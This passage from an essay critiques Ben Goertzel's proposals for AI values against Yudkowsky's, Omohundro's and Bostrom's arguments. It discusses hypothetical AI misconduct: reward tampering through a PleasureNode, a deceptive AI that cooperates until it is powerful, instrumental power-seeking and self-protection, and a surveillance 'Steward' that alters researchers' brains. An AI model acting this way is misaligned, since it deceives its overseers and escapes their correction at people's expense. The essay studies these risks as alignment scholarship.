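Yudkowsky worried most about a case in which only 20% of people are kind or would become kind. The other 80% might approve a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. Yudkowsky refused to build in a list of rights to prevent this, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. He would allow only an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who approves or rejects the predicted outcome. Voluntary Joyous Growth handles this case better, because torture counts as a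 loss of joy under that principle whatever the majority thinks.

The proposal does worse on correction because it has no procedure for revising its three principles. Yudkowsky complained about people who propose "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI without asking what happens if the principles are wrong. He didn't name Goertzel, but Goertzel's proposal is open to the same complaint. Yudkowsky added that human psychology has hundreds of drives, so an AI that pursues a short list will disregard everything left off it. Goertzel hoped that a broad group of people would choose the principle, which would make the choice fairer but wouldn't help if the group later discovered a mistake.

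### Harmony with the universe

Goertzel also argued that his three values agree with the way the universe already works. Patterns give rise to more patterns. Evolution has produced creatures with stronger wills, and if humans are capable of deeper joy than trilobites or pigs, it has produced more joy as well. He called such widespread tendencies "universal attractors" and proposed that, all else equal, an ethical principle is better if it harmonizes with them.

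Earlier in the essay, though, Goertzel had said that reason can't choose a first principle. People can reason about whether a rule serves an ethical system, and whether the system serves a principle, but they must eventually adopt a premise without an argument for it. David Hume attributed that choice to human nature, and Buddhists to a higher self that recognizes its connection with everything else. Goertzel thought both were partly right, and that some principles are convincing because they are attractors that arise in many kinds of system, but he added that this doesn't make them logically correct.

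If so, harmony with the universe can't make a principle good either. It may explain why growth appeals to people and bear on whether an AI would keep the value, but it gives a reason to prefer growth only to someone who already wants that harmony. The universe's tendencies also conflict. Predation and extinction are as natural as growth, and Goertzel admitted he didn't know how to choose between contradictory universal attractors.

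He also attributed his choice of values to modern American culture, which emphasizes individual choice, progress and pleasure, and he acknowledged that he was projecting that culture onto the future. He suggested that this might be appropriate, because countries like America were doing most of the work towards a Transcension. But their lead in technology is no evidence that their values are universal. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute, he still described a goal as out of harmony with the cosmos, and he called this an intuitive feeling.

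The same line of thought led Goertzel to object that Friendly AI goes against nature, in which the old eventually gives way to the new. Friedrich Nietzsche had written that a mature person would know when to die and would die well. Goertzel extended this to a whole species, which might see that its time had passed and end itself gracefully. He called this the "Tao of Speciecide". He wrote that Voluntary Joyous Growth wouldn't favour killing anyone without permission, but that letting a species go would be compassionate if the species wanted it.

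Goertzel immediately said that he was being "intentionally outrageous", that he did not want humanity to destroy itself for any reason, and that he would never act against his own species. He meant the passage as a counterweight to what he saw as too much emphasis on preserving humans. But he wasn't sure whether humanity's survival was best in some general sense, and a legacy of joy, growth and choice mattered much more to him than whether the human race lasted millions of years. The passage also treats a species as though it had one will. In practice some people would want to live, and a collective decision to end the species would override them.

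### Later revisions

Goertzel's later versions of these principles gave humans a more definite place. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) recalled that Goertzel had used "Joy, Growth and Freedom" in 2006 to clarify what Friendly AI means. They described a Friendly AI as one that promotes human joy and growth, individual and collective, while respecting people's freedom to choose. In 2004, Goertzel had written about the universe's joy and growth instead, and had called Joyous Growth definitely un-Friendly.

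Goertzel (2010) proposed a rival to Yudkowsky's scheme in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, where he rewrote the story of Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The AI finds that he is attracted to her because she reminds him of his mother, predicts that a more enlightened Fred would be disgusted, and concludes that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thought most people would be very wary of an AI that treated them like this. He also thought Fred should find out for himself, because outgrowing one's illusions is part of being human.

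The example is effective, but Yudkowsky had anticipated some of it. He wanted the AI to set a few background rules and not manage the details of people's lives, and to require much more agreement before making something happen than before preventing a disaster. However, he regarded the background rules as a guess about what people would want and didn't build them into the starting design.

Goertzel's alternative starts from the goals and beliefs people actually have. He treated goals and beliefs together, because what a goal means often depends on what a person believes. The AI would search for a set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

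- logical consistency
- compactness
- average similarity to the sets that people hold
- evidence for the beliefs

Goertzel preferred a direct search to gradual correction, partly because of experiments with PLN, a program for probabilistic reasoning. When he started with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time, he sometimes ended up with beliefs very different from the originals, even though a consistent set existed close to them.

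This proposal is open to Goertzel's own objections from 2004. Belief in God is common, so the similarity criterion favours it, but Goertzel would presumably think the evidence criterion counts against it. The result depends on how the criteria are weighted, which he again left open. In 2004 he had criticised humaneness because the answer might depend on the method. In this proposal he called the many adjustable settings "a feature not a bug", since different groups could use them to produce different human-friendly goals. He also admitted that his method would probably carry over more of what is bad in humanity than Yudkowsky's would.

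Goertzel and Pitt illustrated the difference between Yudkowsky's method and Goertzel's with the example of Bob Jones, who wants to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Yudkowsky's method drops the desire to kill because it conflicts with Bob's aspiration, while Goertzel's drops it because few people share it. If most people wanted to kill Martians, Goertzel's method might well keep that desire.

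By then he had renamed the idea Coherent Blended Volition, because readers took "aggregated" to mean an average. A blend combines the most important parts of each view into a new whole, and the people involved must agree that it captures enough of what matters to them. Goertzel and Pitt modeled this on a method of joint discussion that had helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid. They wanted people to do the blending themselves, using better internet tools. They saw no strong reason to expect humanity's wishes to converge if a machine extrapolated them. But requiring agreement gives a determined minority something close to a veto, and Goertzel and Pitt didn't explain how billions of people could take part.

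The three principles reappeared in a longer list of goals for OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel was then working on. Goertzel (2015), in *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, named eight:

- joy, growth and choice, across the universe
- continuity, meaning that patterns persist over time
- novelty in what the system perceives, thinks and does
- human pleasure and fulfilment
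- human pleasure with the AGI itself
- the system's own preservation

Continuity is close to the Nostalgia that Goertzel had left out in 2004. He said that continuity, like joy, growth and choice, came from his earlier books *The Hidden Pattern* and *A Cosmist Manifesto*, so he had changed his mind some time before 2015. He described it as a counterbalance to growth and said that the balance between the two helps determine how conservative a system is. Human fulfilment gives the AI a reason to care about people in particular, which the 2004 principle did not. But he included it for practical reasons, to do with early AGI development and fitting AGIs into society, rather than as a basic principle.

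Goertzel again left the weights to each system's designers, and he called the list a "first stab" that closely matched his own values. He thought natural language would usually be the best way to state the goals, with an instruction to the AI not to obsess over the wording. He was also willing to let the system change its top-level goals, because a highly advanced mind stuck with goals from much more primitive minds might develop a contorted psychology. Allowing such changes provides the means of correction that the 2004 principle lacked, but an AI could also eventually drop human fulfilment from the list.

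## Teaching an AI values and deciding when to let it improve itself

In 2002, Goertzel advised AI builders to wire the most general values into the AI's code or hardware and to teach it the rest. He divided his own list of values into "Easy" and "Hard" by how difficult he thought each would be to wire in.

### Easy values, Hard values and the PleasureNode

The Easy values included creating new patterns, knowing a diverse set of patterns, preserving old patterns that have proved valuable, and staying healthy. Goertzel thought a program could measure these mathematically. For example, it could count the patterns it found today that weren't in its memory yesterday, regardless of what they mean.

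Even these values may be harder to wire in than they look. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, Goertzel acknowledged that an exact formula for novelty might take too much computation, so the AI would pursue its own rough estimates instead. If the estimates were bad, the AI could wrongly believe that it was finding novelty and that better estimates wouldn't help.

Goertzel doubted that an AGI needed a separate value for its own health, because it could value itself as a means to being kind and creative. But his team's prototypes did need one, because an early AI has to treat using up all its memory as bad without first working out that this would eventually be bad for other beings. He thought developers might be able to remove this value later.

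The Hard values were preserving life, making other intelligent or living beings happy, and valuing human happiness and existence. A new AI has no concept of life or happiness, and Goertzel thought it would almost certainly have to learn these from experience. He described compassion as indirectly feeling what others feel, and considered it the key to getting AGIs to treat humans well.

The values that protect people are the Hard ones. Goertzel warned that an AI could become superhumanly good at mathematics or weather analysis without learning to tell whether a human was happy. He also expected the Easy values to survive self-modification better than the Hard ones, so his scheme is least reliable for the values that matter most to humans.

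Novamente implemented both kinds of value through the PleasureNode, a loose equivalent of the signals that produce pleasure in a human brain. The system's simplest goal was to increase the node's satisfaction. This is difficult over the long term, so Goertzel expected the system to create many subgoals with no obvious connection to pleasure. The node responded directly when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them or preserved valuable old ones.

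For the Hard values, developers could wait until the AI had a concept of human happiness and then connect that concept to the PleasureNode. But Novamente would spread the concept across many parts of its network, so it would be hard to find and might change when connected. Goertzel preferred training, in which teachers would repeatedly increase the AI's pleasure directly when it was near living things or happy people. This would require good visual and acoustic sensors, which his team had put off for at least a couple of years.

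This kind of training could teach the AI the wrong values. If a teacher presses a button whenever the AI is near a happy person, the AI might learn to value happy people, the teacher's approval or the button press itself. All three fit the training equally well, and the difference may show only once the AI can press the button itself. A self-modifying AI could also set its PleasureNode to the maximum and ignore people. Yudkowsky's 2001 warning about AIs that come to pursue signals applies to this design.

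Goertzel was more concerned about timing. Developers can't attach the value to a concept of happiness until the AI has one, and by then its mind may be too complex for them to adjust usefully.

Philip Sutton replied that developers shouldn't launch an AGI until they had worked out how to hard-wire the critical values. He suggested giving the AGI built-in perception to recognize a few early examples of a concept such as life, then letting it generalize the concept from experience. If Goertzel was right that wiring in the Hard values wouldn't be viable, Sutton's condition would mean not launching an AGI at all.

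Built-in perception must also pick out the right thing. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested hard-wiring superintelligent machines to recognize and value expressions of human happiness. Yudkowsky told him in a June 2006 email that this was a mistake, and that many other AI researchers had made similar ones. For instance, a smile detector may also respond to photographs of smiles, and a machine could produce those more easily than it could make people happy.

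### Principles built into the architecture

In 2004, Goertzel added that an AI's design should embody its principles, so that following any others would seem "profoundly unnatural" to it. Novamente would reward its concept-creating process for producing concepts that contain a lot of new pattern and are pleasant to think about. It would also steer its logical reasoning towards surprising conclusions and those it expected to accompany its own happiness. Growth and joy would then influence thousands of small operations as well as the system's top-level goals.

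This might make the values harder to lose, because of the integration discussed earlier. But the system is rewarded for its own joy and growth, and an AI that enjoys having new ideas doesn't necessarily care whether others enjoy having them too.

The argument is weakest for the value of choice. Novamente consisted of many semi-autonomous software agents, each free to make its own choices within limits set by the whole system. Goertzel took this to mean that the design itself embodied the value of choice. But how an AI's parts treat each other is weak evidence of how the AI treats people. Its agents could freely decide among themselves how to overrule a human.

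Goertzel also proposed a "Universal Mind Simulator", an AI with units dedicated to studying and simulating other minds. He thought this structure would incline it to respect them. Understanding other people helps someone respect their wishes, but it also helps a con artist exploit them. Goertzel found this version of AI Buddha both more appealing and riskier than AI Big Brother.

### AI Buddha, AI Big Brother and the plan for choosing

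Goertzel argued that AI Big Brother was worth considering because doing nothing is dangerous too. He thought that advanced nanotechnology or genetic engineering might eventually let a moderately intelligent person destroy all life on Earth. He didn't expect people to give up such technologies voluntarily, and he thought safeguards would work only with worldwide surveillance. An AI Buddha might take over the development of these technologies from humans, while an AI Big Brother would stop people from misusing them.

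Goertzel's less sinister name for AI Big Brother was the "Singularity Steward". It would be somewhat smarter than humans but would want to keep itself and the human condition much as they were, apart from improvements such as less disease and hunger. It would search surveillance data for people developing dangerous technology. It might scan brains worldwide for thoughts about self-modifying AI, and in extreme cases alter the brains of rebellious researchers. Otherwise people could live as they liked, perhaps in small city-states of like-minded citizens, and make progress in mathematics, music and art. The Steward would also do slow, careful research towards a Transcension, but would go ahead with one only if it and the vast majority of humans agreed.

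Goertzel thought a Steward would be much easier to build than a self-improving AI because it only had to stay stable. He worried more about the politics, because whichever power bloc built the Steward would probably use it for its own interests. He hoped to reduce this danger by combining the Steward with a "Global Brain", an AGI that would gather and synthesize the thoughts of people all over the world. But an AI that is supposed to wait for people to agree can produce that agreement itself if it can read and alter their brains.

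By 2012, Goertzel and Pitt were calling a similar system an "AGI Nanny" and were no longer sure that it would be easier to build than a self-improving AGI. Like a nanny whose charges have grown up, it would give up control once people had learned enough about AGI and ethics. They didn't know how it could come to power ethically, or what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. Goertzel also discussed the idea in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* issue on the Singularity.

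Goertzel's 2004 plan for choosing between the two futures had three stages:

1. Study sub-human AI and other Transcension technologies quickly but carefully.
2. Present the findings to the public, and educate as many people as possible so that they can help judge them.
3. If self-modifying AGI looks too dangerous, build a Steward and proceed slowly. If the danger seems acceptable compared with the alternatives, build AGIs as fast as possible and teach them the chosen ethics.

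In either case, he added, "Hope for the best!" He gave no threshold for "too dangerous", so two people could accept the same findings and still disagree about what to do. He also admitted that experiments on simple AIs would have limited value, because a Transcension makes earlier expectations obsolete.

Yudkowsky had raised a more specific problem in an email exchange with Goertzel. Suppose a programmer who thinks morality is enlightened self-interest builds a completely selfish AI. While the AI depends on the programmer, it learns that cooperation serves its interests, so it behaves well, which seems to confirm the programmer's theory. Once it is far more intelligent than humans, it realizes that cooperation no longer does. The experiments would not reveal this beforehand. If there is a 10% chance that an AI is selfish in this way, and both selfish and benevolent AIs pass every test, the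 chance is still 10% after a thousand passes.

Yudkowsky gave this example in answer to Goertzel, who had said that safe progress might require a systematic theory of AI morality, but that he expected to find out by experimenting. Yudkowsky argued that without such a theory, Goertzel couldn't know whether he needed one. Experiments could still reveal many ordinary failures, such as values that drift or concepts the AI learns wrongly. But they can't rule out a failure that appears only when the AI becomes powerful, unless researchers can check its reasons as well as its behaviour. Goertzel did want teachers to spend a good deal of their time studying the inside of the young AI's "brain", which might help if they could understand what they found.

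### Whether an AI would seek power without being told to

A finding that self-modifying AIs tend to become power-seeking would have led Goertzel to choose the Steward, but he considered this unlikely. In what he called the "Megalomaniac AI" scenario, any sufficiently intelligent AI would seize all the computing power in the universe. He attributed this idea mainly to "rampant anthropomorphism". He accepted that such an AI would be hard to stop once it got going, but thought that few starting points would lead to one. He wrote that somebody would probably have to program in a lust for power to create it.

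Stephen Omohundro challenged this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which appeared in a conference volume that Goertzel co-edited. As Goertzel and Pitt summarize it, Omohundro argued that any advanced AI will very likely try to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals. An AI doesn't need a lust for power to behave this way. One that wants only to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if somebody switches it off. Bostrom's related "instrumental convergence thesis", in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many different intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

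Voluntary Joyous Growth is one of the goals that would give an AI a reason to acquire more matter and energy, since maximizing new patterns and happy minds takes both. Only the value placed on choice would restrain it, and Goertzel had not settled how much weight that value should have. His prototypes also needed a value for their own health, so he had already built in a simple form of self-protection.

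Omohundro's argument undermines Goertzel's claim that a power-seeking AI would probably need an explicit desire for power. It doesn't show that every AI will try to take over, because resources can be useful to an AI but not worth getting, especially if it cares about the people it would take them from.

Goertzel responded to this kind of argument in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015), his review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky's case had some logical foundation, but that they often talked as if they had shown disaster was likely when they had shown only that it was possible. He also argued that the dangers they described apply to AIs that maximize a reward, not to AI in general. That's a fair distinction, but the Novamente of 2002 seems to be the dangerous kind, since its simplest goal was to satisfy its PleasureNode.

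### Raising AGIs among people

From 2007 onwards, Goertzel put more emphasis on how people should treat a young AGI. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, proposed rules that both humans and AGIs should follow:

- Act in ways that you would want others to imitate in similar situations.
- Act so that others can understand your principles.
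- Don't expect anyone to follow a principle unless they have experienced many examples of it.
- Follow principles that you would be happy to see as universal laws.
- Keep your principles roughly consistent with each other.

They acknowledged that nobody can fully satisfy all five, so an agent has to balance them according to the situation. They thought no simple rule could replace this judgment. A rule against harming humans, for example, has to cover cases where one human attacks another. If it permits some harm for the greater good, it resembles the excuse people have given for genocide. They concluded that AGIs need to learn ethics from experiences they share with humans, much as children do. An AGI that learns by imitation will also notice when its teachers don't follow their own rules.

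Bugaj and Goertzel feared that an AGI might turn against people who tried to restrict its growth, as a malicious teenager might. This fear is odd coming from Goertzel, who had dismissed the power-hungry AI as anthropomorphism, because resenting oppressive parents is at least as human as craving power. But he and Bugaj also thought only a "truly irresponsible" team would create an unrestricted AGI without first practising ethical training on a version with capped intelligence.

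Goertzel and Pitt added that lessons should suit the AGI's stage of development, so it should learn to share with its peers before it learns about abstract justice. They planned to have human players teach game characters controlled by OpenCog. They also wanted early self-improvement to be fairly slow, and the AGI to be strongly motivated to consult people about changes to itself. Unlike Yudkowsky, who had wanted to keep a young AI off the internet, they wanted it to have close contact with many people there.

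In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel turned the case for teaching into a "Value Learning Thesis". He thought an AI would very likely adopt human values if people consistently taught it those values in real situations while it grew to human-level intelligence, and if it had little computing power to spare. Under those conditions, adopting the values would be easier than faking them. Liars have to keep track of complicated stories, and people who live in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt its ways.

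However, faking may not be much harder than being honest. An honest AI and a deceptive one both have to understand what their teachers value, which is the complicated part. Beyond that, the deceptive AI needs only a simple goal of its own and a reason to wait. The condition about spare computing power also no longer holds once the AI improves itself or gets more hardware.

In his second thesis, the "Value Evolution Thesis", Goertzel expected that an AI with human values that improved itself carefully and reversed obvious mistakes would lead to roughly the same range of future minds as humans who enhanced themselves equally carefully. The thesis applies only if those values include the belief that a mind's patterns matter more than what it runs on. He didn't expect today's values to survive in either case, just as many of the values of cavemen haven't. So even if the thesis is true, present-day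 people might hate the result. In *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel called his two theses "far from definitively proven" but more solid than Bostrom's.

### Goertzel's case against stopping

The Singularity Institute was more pessimistic. *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010) summarizes its view that an advanced AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably undergo a hard takeoff, and that the resulting superintelligence probably wouldn't keep humans around because most possible minds don't fit complex and fragile human values. Goertzel thought the reasoning made sense if one accepted the premises, but he didn't accept them.

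Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI Friendly. A proof would need a formal definition of Friendliness, major advances in mathematics and perhaps a formal model of the physical world. They recommended developing AGI sooner, because the same ideas would progress more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022 or 2032, leaving more time to study the ethics. This works only if early development doesn't also attract money and competition that speed up progress, but they expected exciting results to attract more resources.

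Goertzel still held a similar view in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reply, *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000 to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (Clark, 2025) approvingly quotes a passage from the reply in which Goertzel accepted that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". This is a reasonable objection to certainty of doom, but the case for caution doesn't depend on certainty, and Goertzel's own 2004 plan called for a Steward if the dangers merely seemed too great.

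In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt thought practical work on human-level AGI was in no danger of outpacing ethical theory. Goertzel had wanted experiments and public education to come before any decision about letting AI improve itself, but AI companies now use their own models to help write the code and do the research for later ones as part of ordinary commercial work. This work also differs from the experiments Goertzel planned in 2004, in which researchers would let simple AIs modify themselves repeatedly and see which values lasted.
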